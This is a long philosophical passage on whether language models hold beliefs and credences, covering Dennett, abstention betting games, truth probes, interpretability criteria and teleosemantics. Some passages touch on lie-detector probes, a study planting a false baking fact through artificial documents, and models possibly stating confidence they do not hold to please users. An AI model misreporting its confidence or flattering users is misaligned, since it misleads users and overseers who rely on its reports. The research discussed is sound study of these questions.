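In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If each row goes ten black, ten white, ten black and so on, with a few errors, sending that rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a plain list of exceptions stops saving space at around 90 errors, though more efficient codes can handle more errors.

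Beliefs are patterns of this kind. "She thinks Fincher directed it" is a short description of many things she would say, write, bet on and look up. The description is still useful even if she occasionally misspeaks.

Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both get rich by betting on them, each treating some of what the other predicts as noise. He imagined two people whose accounts of the beliefs and desires of an acquaintance, Ella, are equally good overall but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if she does, the person who predicted it might not have the better account, because the other's successes elsewhere could make up for the miss. Dennett thought that in such a case there was no deeper fact about what Ella believed.

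### Thermostats and lookup tables

Critics usually object that this theory counts too many things as believers. A lectern stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett ruled the lectern out because people learn nothing by attributing beliefs to it. They already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs to fit.

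Dennett counted the thermostat as a believer, but one with hardly any beliefs, which themselves have hardly any content. Saying that it believes the room is too cold attributes too much to it, because the same device with different attachments could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. But an engineer could add a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to shop around for fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal changes, and makes it more reasonable to say that its states are about the heat in this room. Dennett thought that there was no single point at which it became a real believer.

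On this scale, a barometer is close to the plain thermostat. A large language model is far from it, because whatever leads it to answer "Fincher" also affects its answers about *Fight Club*'s style, the director's other films and who might have won an award in 1999. It would be hard to reinterpret all these answers as being about another subject, such as trains. But Dennett's improved thermostat gets much of its content from interacting with an actual room, while a chatbot is connected to Fincher through text. Systems that also handle images and operate other software have more connections to the world, but few of those connections involve film directors.

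Ned Block's version of the complaint is harder to answer. He imagined a machine that converses by looking up the user's words in a table of every possible exchange and printing the reply it finds there. The intentional stance would predict the machine's replies as well as a person's, yet the machine seems to have no thoughts. Dennett could reply that nobody could build such a table, because the number of possible conversations grows far too fast as they get longer. He argued that, for the same reason, passing his test severely constrains what can be inside a system. This seems right about machines that could exist, but it still implies that Block's imaginary machine has beliefs, which many people will find hard to accept. Language models do not work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models produce text found nowhere in their training data and can memorise only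 a limited amount.

### The coin detector

A sceptic can grant all of this and still say that a model's states are about Fincher only because people use and interpret them that way. Dennett (1988) argued in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that human thoughts have no better kind of aboutness. His example was a drinks machine that accepts American quarters, which he called the two-bitser.

When someone inserts a quarter, the two-bitser goes into a state that Dennett called Q. Q means "this is a quarter" only because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. For the same reason, a metal slug that triggers Q has caused an error. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas on the same metal blanks as quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the two-bitser for its ability to detect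 quarter-balboas, Q comes to mean "this is a quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a slug, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

Most philosophers would accept this about vending machines. To extend it to people, Dennett imagined someone who wants to see the 25th century and has herself frozen inside a robot. For 400 years the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with other robots. Anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's plans are about things only because of its designer's purposes. But Richard Dawkins described human beings as survival machines that natural selection built for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality comes from its designer's purposes, ours comes from natural selection. Since natural selection has no thoughts, there may be no fact about exactly what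 a state means when it is unclear what the state was selected for.

*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's discussion does not establish that the contents of thoughts are derived. Someone could accept his comparison and conclude instead that people have original intentionality even though natural selection built them, so a sufficiently capable robot might have it too. Both conclusions count against the idea that a machine can't have beliefs simply because somebody made it for a purpose, and a defender of model beliefs needs nothing more from the two-bitser example.

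### From bets to a degree of belief

Most of Dennett's examples concern plain belief, but an interpreter can also infer credences from choices among bets, as behaviourists do. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed this in the 1920s. The interpreter needs more than one choice, because a woman who pays £5 for a ticket worth £10 if Fincher directed *Fight Club* could have any credence above 0.5.

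Declining to answer can work like refusing a bet. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining. If its credence that its answer is right is $c$, its expected score from answering is $c - 3(1-c) = 4c - 3$, which is positive only if $c$ is above 0.75. So if the model answers "Fincher", and we assume that it wants points, its credence is above 0.75. The answer doesn't show whether that credence is 0.8 or 0.99.

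To test this more closely, a researcher has to vary the penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the credence is above $L/(1+L)$.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Best choice at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | answer |
| 3 | 75% | answer |
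| 3.5 | 77.8% | answer |
| 4.5 | 81.8% | abstain |
| 5 | 83.3% | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | abstain |

A model that answers at penalties up to 3.5 and abstains at 4.5 and above is behaving as if its credence were between 0.778 and 0.818. This pattern would justify attributing a credence of 0.8 to the model, and it can be noisy. Since a model's output is partly random, the model might answer in nearly every trial at a penalty of 2, about half at 4 and hardly any at 8, and 0.8 would still be a good short description of what it does.

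If the model also reports 80% when asked, its report matches its choices. Another model might report 80% but keep answering until the penalty reaches 15. Its credence under the intentional stance would then be about 0.94, and its report would misstate that credence even if the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time.

The stated 80% would not help anyone predict the model's choices if those choices were the same whatever figure it gave. For example, a model might answer every question at every penalty, whether it reports 80% or 30%, perhaps because its developers trained it always to answer or because it is indifferent to points. Its reports might still be well calibrated and therefore useful to its users, but on Dennett's theory its choices in the game would give no reason to call those reports expressions of belief.

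A confidence score that doesn't affect an AI system's other behavior is not necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong, because people produce such figures too. Dennett imagined a diner who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter, "How many?" The diner's desire was never that precise. Dennett thought that putting beliefs into words can likewise require more precision than the beliefs have, and he distinguished beliefs from opinions, which are roughly bets on the truth of a particular sentence. A user who asks an AI system for a percentage may be asking for the same kind of excess precision, and the system will reply with a number whether or not anything else about it is that precise.

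#### What one game leaves open

The calculation assumed that a lost point matters as much as a gained one. A model with a credence of only 0.75 that weighted losses three-quarters as much as gains would also switch at a penalty of 4, since $0.75 - 0.75 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0$. Two interpretations would then fit the game equally well, much like the two accounts of Ella.

She can separate them with questions whose chances are known. She could tell the model that an urn holds 100 balls, 75 of them red, and offer the same points for betting that the next ball will be red. A model that weighs gains and losses equally should stop betting when the penalty passes 3. One that gives losses less weight would keep betting until the penalty passed 4, and she could correct for this when working out its credence about the film.

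The game is also narrow. A ten-line program that stores the number 0.8 could play it perfectly, and nobody would want to say that the program has a view on Fincher. Dennett required a believer to be predictable "reliably and voluminously", and the program is reliably predictable only in this game. If a model has a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film, this should also show outside the game. The model should be readier to look up the answer when a mistake would be serious, and less willing to bet on Fincher after reading a poster that credits someone else.

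### Quasi-beliefs and felt confidence

Someone who found all this in a model might still hesitate to call it belief. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the word "quasi-belief" instead. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivists, who include Dennett on most readings, treat this same condition as a theory of what belief is. Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. His position is close to the one Dennett held in 1971.

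The term has practical uses. A programmer may need to know whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, because the code will differ, and she can find out without a theory of mind. Similarly, a model that switches at a penalty of 4 has a quasi-credence of about 0.8. Using the term doesn't deny that the model has real credences, although the prefix can suggest that it does. A confidence score of 80% that has no effect on the model's behavior doesn't express even a quasi-credence.

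Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see no need for the prefix. As Millière and Buckner describe their argument, people who use chatbots say, and literally mean, that the chatbot answered their question. Answering only makes sense together with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that the chatbot answered also justifies saying that it has beliefs. The argument's weak point is its appeal to how people talk, since people also say that their phone told them it would rain, and few would conclude that the phone has a belief about the weather.

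The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks that a system's dispositions could show whether it has beliefs, without any study of how it works inside. But his list of dispositions is longer than Dennett's. Someone who believes there is beer in the kitchen fridge will go there when she wants a beer (a behavioural disposition). If she learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen, she will conclude that there is beer near Jennifer (a cognitive disposition). She will also feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none (a phenomenal disposition, meaning a disposition to have an experience).

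For language models, he suggests writing "belief*" to leave out the experiences. A model believes* a claim if it regularly affirms the claim when asked, uses it where relevant, rarely denies it and reaches the conclusions that follow from it. He thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France, because it was hard to talk the model out of this. He did not think it believed* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table.

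For credence, this raises the question of whether being 80% sure requires any feeling of confidence. Ramsey gave a good reason not to measure credence by feeling. People feel almost nothing about what they are surest of, such as that the floor will hold, so a scale based on intensity of feeling would put their firmest beliefs near the bottom. Schwitzgebel's account can accommodate this because it requires only a disposition to feel, not a current feeling. Someone crossing a room has no feeling about the floor, but she would be astonished if it gave way.

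If language models have no experiences, though, they lack even the disposition to have them. A model could then have the behavioural and cognitive parts of a credence of 0.8 but not the experiential part. Whether to call that a credence or only a credence* may be partly a decision about how to use the word. Schwitzgebel expects people to leave the asterisk unpronounced and so come to decide that models have beliefs. That could well happen, but it would not be evidence about whether the models have experiences.

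### When the wording changes the answer

Dennett's theory requires a stable pattern of behavior, but models sometimes give a different answer when a user rephrases the question. According to Millière and Buckner, this instability is a main reason why Goldstein and Levinstein do not say that models clearly have beliefs, even though they think there is good evidence that models represent the world.

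Some changes of answer don't count against a system having beliefs. "Are you sure?" suggests that the speaker has doubts, and a reasonable listener might take that into account. Dennett never claimed that people's behavior fits the pattern perfectly either. He thought that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory views, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Chalmers similarly argues that a consistent core is enough for a language model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if its answers on other subjects are too erratic to support any.

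This is a better defence of plain belief than of credence. A model might switch at a penalty of 4 when the question is "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and at 9 when it is "*Fight Club* was directed by whom?" Under both wordings it behaves as if it thinks Fincher probably directed the film. But the implied credence rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though the rewording gave the model no new evidence. An interpreter could reasonably attribute a range from 0.8 to 0.9. If the switching point varied between 1 and 19, the range would be 0.5 to 0.95, and there would be little point in attributing a degree of belief at all. So the theory can allow for some inconsistency in a model, but the credences it attributes will then be vaguer than the model's percentages.

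### Whose credence is it?

If a user asks a chatbot to play a flat-earther, it may well write that it is 99% sure the Earth is flat. Nobody would take this as the model's own credence. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks chatbots are always playing a part, even when the part is a helpful assistant.

His best example is a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks it yes-or-no questions. When she gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If she regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A human player would have chosen an object at the start, but the chatbot had not. An assistant's "I'm 80% sure" could likewise be a line that suits the character it plays and the conversation so far.

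A human actor playing a flat-earther still believes the Earth is round. Shanahan denies that there is any such actor behind a model's characters. In his view, the underlying network can produce many characters but has no beliefs of its own.

A follower of Dennett can accept most of this, because the intentional stance doesn't have to be aimed at the network. Chalmers has asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Something that lasts as long as the conversation would be a better candidate than the network's weights or the computer that runs them. The same weights serve huge numbers of conversations at once and may support Fincher in one and Coppola in another, and a company can move a conversation to a different computer between messages. A stable pattern of choices within one conversation could belong to whatever lasts as long as that conversation. Developers also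 train chatbots to keep much the same assistant character, so if the pattern recurs across conversations, it is natural to speak of what "the model" believes.

The penalty game could help show how far a credence belongs to a character. A researcher could ask the model to play once as a nervous accountant and once as a reckless gambler. The gambler will presumably keep answering at higher penalties, but this could reflect a greater taste for risk rather than a different belief. To separate the two, the researcher could compare each character's bets on Fincher with its bets on drawing a red ball from an urn. If both characters bet on Fincher exactly as they bet on an urn with 80 red balls in 100, they share a credence of 0.8 about the film. If the gambler treats Fincher like an urn with 95 red balls and the accountant treats him like one with 60, their credences differ, and an 80% from the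 usual assistant would be evidence only of what that character believes.

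## The case from belief-like internal states

A model that stops answering at the right penalties for error behaves as if it were 80% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but mentalists don't think such behavior is enough for belief. Representationalists hold that a system believes something only if a state inside it represents that thing as true and plays the role of a belief, such as guiding what the system says and does. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, doesn't meet this condition. Its replies about *Fight Club* may be faultless, but no single state that represents Fincher as the director guides them all.

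*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes how researchers can apply this view to a network by taking the functions that belief has in everyday psychology and looking for an internal state that performs them. That would be very hard to do with a living brain, but engineers can record every number that a language model computes, change any of them and rerun the model from the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access makes up for weak evidence from behaviour. Bets, for example, are weaker evidence of belief in a model than in a person, because a model can't collect its winnings and it isn't clear that it would care about them.

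### Tracking the truth to predict text

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reject the kind of argument some sceptics make, that looking for beliefs in language models is pointless because developers train them only to predict text. In their view, the sceptics wrongly infer how a system does its job from what the job is. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, not true beliefs as such, yet people track the truth about many things because it is hard to find food or avoid predators otherwise.

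An online summary of their argument, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*, opens with a story by the writer Scott Alexander about two angels watching human chemists. One angel is impressed by what the chemists have realised. The other replies that they haven't truly realised anything and are only relating the physical world to their own thoughts "in a mechanical way". An angel who knew enough about neurons could say the same about any human achievement.

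Tracking the truth could help a model predict text. Plot summaries, quiz answers, interviews and reviews all mention who directed *Fight Club*, so a network that stores this fact once and uses it everywhere can continue many sentences that were not in its training data. But it could also predict well by tracking something else, such as which claims people usually accept. People usually accept that David Fincher directed the film, so a network that tracked acceptance would name him correctly without tracking whether the claim is true.

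Levinstein and Herrmann's reply refutes an argument that models can't have beliefs, but, as they accept, it doesn't show that models have them. They treat that as a question for experiments.

### What the early truth probes found

The usual tool for such experiments is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, which are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A researcher gives the model a true or false sentence and copies the list of activations $h$ at one layer. The probe never sees the sentence. In the simplest kind, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

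$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The researcher adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones, then tries the probe on new sentences. If it works, the activations contain information that separates true sentences from false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a truth direction.

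In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained similar but more complex probes and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". They report that adding negations to a set of common facts cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, when random guessing would get 50%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

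To see how a probe could fail like this, suppose one activation is high for true sentences and another is high for sentences that pair words that often occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". If no sentence contains "not", the two activations rise and fall together, and a probe can use either. They differ on "Paris is not the capital of France", which is false but contains words that often occur together.

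Collin Burns and colleagues had tried another approach in 2022, which didn't require anyone to tell the probe which sentences were true. They relied on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. Their probe looks at both and learns to keep this total small:

$$\big(p(s)+p(\text{not-}s)-1\big)^2+\big(\min\{p(s),\,p(\text{not-}s)\}\big)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, and the other term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also worked poorly with rewording. They think this is because too many properties satisfy the formula. If most Westerners believe a claim, they generally don't believe its negation, so "most Westerners believe this" would satisfy it nearly as well as "this is true".

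Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024, which used the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to sort unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy. But it's still unclear what the probe detects. Researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, which rules out test items like "humans have free will", and undisputed truths also tend to be widely believed and easy to look up.

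### Four conditions

Because neither accuracy nor consistency was enough to identify a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that a state should meet together. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as belief-like.

**Accuracy.** The decoded state should mostly be right about things the model ought to know. If a model can answer every simple question about European capitals but the state marks "Paris is in France" as true no more often than "Paris is in Spain", something else must explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable. A model trained on an encyclopedia full of lies might draw sensible conclusions from bad evidence, and many philosophers would say it had false beliefs. They required accuracy instead because truth is easier to check and true beliefs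 better explain success.

**Coherence** means that rewording a claim shouldn't change the result, and that a claim and its negation should get opposite results. The early probes failed this test. A state would also fail if it marked "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the state to cover combinations of claims. If a method works for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and".

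**Uniformity** means that the same way of decoding the state should work across subjects. If a probe works for numbers but not for cities, researchers can't use it to find out what a model takes to be true about a subject they haven't already tested. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of this kind of failure in 2023, when the truth direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. *How Well Do Truth Probes Generalise?* compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and suggested that truth probes carry over to new subjects better in larger models.

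The model has to **use** the state when it works out what to write, as a believer uses a belief. Suppose it is raining, a user can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters the model's activations so that the state marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using the state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model computes but does not use.

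Changing the activations in this way is called activation steering, and it provides the best evidence that a model uses the internal state. But a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the model's output somehow, so the output has to change in a way that a change of belief would produce. Marks and Tegmark altered the supposed truth state and checked whether the model switched between "True" and "False" when asked to judge a statement. That is a good start, but a belief should also affect answers to questions that don't mention it.

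A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes a test of this wider influence. Researchers gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, either in its prompt or through further training on artificial documents. They then asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. An oven wears out at a different rate if it runs hotter, so the claim could affect the estimate even if nobody mentioned cakes. The model took the claim into account with both methods. The experiment shows that information a model has taken in can affect distant conclusions, but it doesn't identify the state responsible.

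A model can also use an internal state that seems to track the truth poorly. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined models that gave a wrong answer and sometimes retracted it. Probes trained to predict whether statements were correct couldn't distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones while it was giving them. But they were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract, and steering the model towards treating an answer as correct made it retract less. When asked a separate checking question, the same models often showed that they had the right information. One interpretation is that a model, like a person, can briefly take its own wrong answer to be true. If so, a probe's reading at one moment may not match what the model "knows" in a more settled sense.

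Some of the four conditions reflect researchers' needs more than the nature of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity condition is pragmatic. If a network tracked the truth about films in one way and about cities in another, they would grant that it had beliefs in some sense. So failing that condition doesn't prove that a model has no beliefs. The use condition is different, because under all of these theories a state must affect what the model does to be a belief.

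### Testing models against the conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

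Large models did well on the accuracy condition, as their activations strongly separated true statements from false ones. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use condition. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, which supports the uniformity condition. The results were especially encouraging for attention heads.

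This is stronger evidence for model beliefs than the early probes gave, but the result on uniformity depends on varied training data. A probe trained on cities, numbers and animals together can find what those subjects have in common. Varied data matters most for subjects outside the training data, because that is where a researcher would want to rely on the probe.

Mendozza and Søgaard rate coherence as only moderate across models, based on calibrated probes and on testing probes from one dataset on another. Incoherence, like answers that change under rewording, matters more for credence than for plain belief. Suppose a state decodes to 0.9 for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and 0.25 for "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*". Both results are on the right side of 0.5, so it would be reasonable to say that the model believes he directed it. But the first figure implies a credence of 0.9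 that he did, and the second implies 0.75.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have attitudes such as belief. They mention minimal functionalism, a modest version of the idea that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. None of the four results would persuade someone who thinks belief also requires experience or a body.

### Does a believer need goals?

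In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (revised 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act, since nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of the two. A state that only marks claims as true would not meet this standard. They think the evidence for representations is strong and the evidence for dispositions is unsettled.

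The main example is a small network called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. Probes trained on its activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might contain only the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to compute the board from that list. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations thought to represent a square. The network's next moves changed to suit the altered board, so the network was using the information.

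Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models also meet other conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Some theories require the relations between representations to mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map do. Researchers found that text-only models arrange colour words roughly according to how similar people judge the colours to be. Other theories require a history of selection, which Goldstein and Levinstein think training can provide. They also acknowledge later work suggesting that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly by a patchwork of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning from a representation of the board.

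They reject the objection that a model can't act because it only produces text. Much of what people do now happens in text, and someone who lived entirely through text could obviously have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, models that can edit files and run programs. These agents break a task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes the bug is in a certain file.

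They give three reasons for hesitating. A coding agent gets its goal from the user's instructions, it usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, and its behaviour comes from several sources that may not form one set of aims. The first is a weak objection to belief, since an employee told to fix a bug can still have beliefs about where it is. The third is more serious and is connected to the instability under rewording, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the greatest threat.

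They suggest two replies. Each conversation might have its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour, and the model might often say things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, and a model says "80%" to one user and "95%" to another because it is trying to please them both, it may well have a credence, but neither figure reliably expresses it.

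### From true or false to how likely

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether a model separates true claims from false ones, so a probe's output of 0.8 does not show that the model is 80% sure.

Suppose a model tags every sentence it reads as either true or false, and 80% of the sentences it tags as true are true. A probe trained on these sentences will learn to output 0.8 whenever it detects the "true" tag, because 80% of those sentences are marked true in the researcher's list of correct answers. The probe's output will be well calibrated, yet nothing in the model corresponds to being 80% sure of anything.

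Probes are usually graded by whether their output is on the correct side of 0.5, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally for a true sentence. An accuracy of 94% therefore doesn't tell us whether the model has a graded state. Burns and colleagues' method is even less suitable for detecting one. Being completely unsure of a claim means having a credence of 0.5 in it and 0.5 in its negation, but their formula gives those outputs a penalty of 0.25 and outputs of 1 and 0 no penalty.

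Herrmann and Levinstein would test the accuracy of credences with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which someone expects the highest reward if she states her actual credence. Their example pays $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars for a stated credence of $x$ in a claim that turns out to be true, and $1-x^2$ dollars if it turns out to be false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects 84 cents if she says 0.8, 80 cents if she says 1 and 75 cents if she says 0.5. A researcher can apply the same rule to the numbers she decodes from a model. The rule distinguishes 0.51 from 0.99, but the probe in the tagging example could still score fairly well, so the researcher also needs to check that the state itself varies.

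The state for Fincher should vary with the evidence, weakening after one poster that credits Sofia Coppola and weakening further after a second. The strengths should also fit together roughly as probabilities do. If the model gives Fincher 0.8, there is only 0.2 left for Coppola and everyone else. (Whether models' numbers pass tests of this sort is a separate question.)

The degree of the state must also affect what the model does. If a researcher steers the state partway from certain to unsure, the model should be more likely to look up the answer and should decline to answer at a lower penalty for being wrong. If nothing changes until the model switches from "Fincher" to "Coppola", the state's intermediate values aren't working as degrees of belief. Researchers can also look for states that change the confidence a model reports, but such a state might track how often the model gets similar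 questions right rather than being a credence about Fincher.

#### A graded state in a letter game

Recent research has found states with several of these features, though only for artificial subjects. Suppose a machine prints a long row of Fs and Qs and has three settings, which it rarely changes. It prints F 90% of the time on setting A, 10% on B and 50% on C. Someone who is certain that the machine is on C gives an F next a probability of 0.5. So does someone who has ruled out C and thinks A and B are equally likely. They make the same prediction but have quite different credences about the machine. Now the machine prints an F. The first person still gives another F a probability of 0.5. The second now has a credence of 0.9 that the machine is on A, so she gives another F a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

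In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for this second kind of information in six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used 40 imaginary machines of this general type, called hidden Markov models, and designed most of them for the study so that the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They gave the language models rows of 20,000 letters from these machines, with no explanation. Then they trained linear probes to recover an ideal observer's credences about the machine's hidden state after each letter.

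The probes' best results accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the ideal observer's credences. When the researchers shuffled the credences so that they no longer matched the letters, the probes recovered almost nothing. The probes also found information beyond the probabilities of the next letter where theory predicted it, and found none for the one family of machines, out of four, whose ideal credences contain no such information.

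The models also used the information. The researchers overwrote the part of the activations that a probe had picked out. The models predicted about as well as before when the new value fitted the letters so far, but much worse when it was unrelated to them. For most combinations of machine and model, the researchers could also get better predictions from the activations than the model itself produced. This is a small-scale example of a system whose internal state is more accurate than what it expresses, a possibility that matters for confidence scores.

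Goldstein and Levinstein had already said that similar results from smaller networks, reported by Adam Shai and colleagues in 2024, showed what are in effect the networks' credences. The word seems apt for the letter game because the state is graded, changes with the evidence, and is about the source of the letters, which the network never sees. But the experiment doesn't reveal a common scale of likelihood that a model could use for films, capital cities and the weather, since a probe trained for one machine worked well for similar machines and poorly for dissimilar ones. A model needs such a scale, or something with the same function, for "80%" to express the same degree of belief on every subject.

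#### Beliefs and desires that look alike

Keeling and Street raise a different problem. A probe might succeed because it has found a state that isn't belief-like, such as a desire that happens to correlate with truth. Developers reward chatbots for accurate answers, so a chatbot could have a state that marks how much it "wants" to assert a sentence. Among simple factual claims, this state would be stronger for the true ones. It could vary in strength, be opposite for a claim and its negation, and work the same way for films and cities, and steering it could change what the chatbot says. The state would then meet all four conditions, and a researcher could mistake it for a credence.

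She could separate the two by changing the task but not the facts. Suppose she asks the chatbot for a believable wrong answer for a film quiz, and it picks Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club*. A state that marks what the chatbot is trying to assert should move to Coppola, while a belief should stay with Fincher, because the chatbot needs the right answer to be sure of writing a wrong one. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that liars do better with true beliefs. If the state is a credence of 0.8 in Fincher, it should stay near 0.8 whether the chatbot is trying to inform someone or trick them.

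## Teleosemantics and whether the states have content of their own

Suppose a researcher finds a state in a chatbot that is strong when the chatbot names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* and weaker after it reads a poster crediting someone else. Altering the state also alters the answer. She would like to call the state confidence that Fincher directed the film, but it could instead be tracking the fact that the words "Fincher" and "*Fight Club*" often occur together, that most people believe he directed it, or that a quizmaster would accept his name. All of these facts go along with his having directed the film, so the state's present behaviour may not show which of them, if any, it tracks instead.

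According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its history. Roughly, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to track. If this applies to language models, their states could have content of their own, not only content derived from the people who interpret them. Two chatbots with equally good confidence scores could then have states about different things because their developers trained them differently.

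### How a state can be wrong

The simplest theory of content is that a thought is about whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. She is mistaken. But small foxes sometimes cause thoughts of this type, so on this theory her thought means "there is a cat or a small fox", which is true. The theory makes mistakes impossible, because the cause of any would-be mistake becomes part of the thought's content.

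The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it affects confidence too. If a chatbot's state is strong both for true answers and for false ones that sound right, a purely causal theory makes it mean "true or right-sounding", so the chatbot could never be overconfident. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that research comparing the activations of different models can't solve the problem, because it measures only how activations vary with one another and with the input.

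Teleosemanticists try to explain how a state can misrepresent something by using the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a by-product. Something can have a function that it fails to perform. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage has left it unable to do so. In the same way, a state could have the function of tracking cats and still occur when there is only a fox. Nobody has to intend these functions, so the theory doesn't explain one mind's thoughts by appealing to another's.

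In teleosemantic theories, most functions come from natural selection, but learning can also produce them. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, argues that a process can give structures functions by keeping some and discarding others, even if nothing reproduces. Applying these theories to a neural network requires this broader account, because the network's weights don't reproduce. Training only adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's score.

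Ruth Millikan adds that a representation is a message between a producer and a consumer that have evolved or learned to work together. When a beaver sees danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the splash dive for cover. Diving saved their ancestors' lives only when danger was near, so the splash means that there is danger here, now. A beaver that slaps its tail at a floating log has given a false alarm, even though the log caused the slap. False alarms can be common, as long as the splash coincided with danger often enough in the past for diving to help beavers survive. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to monkeys that climb trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the three calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively.

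The standard example is a frog catching a fly. When something small and dark moves past, the frog's visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Shooting out the tongue benefited ancestral frogs only when the thing was food. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore means that there is frog food at a certain place. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it, the signal is false, even though the frog's eyes and tongue are working normally. A state can therefore misrepresent the world without any malfunction.

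Some signals come in degrees, as a credence does. When a honeybee dances to direct other bees to flowers, the length of one part of the dance varies with the distance. Each length gets its meaning from a rule that covers the whole range of dances. A confidence state could work the same way, with greater strength standing for a greater chance of being right.

#### Flies, food or small dark things

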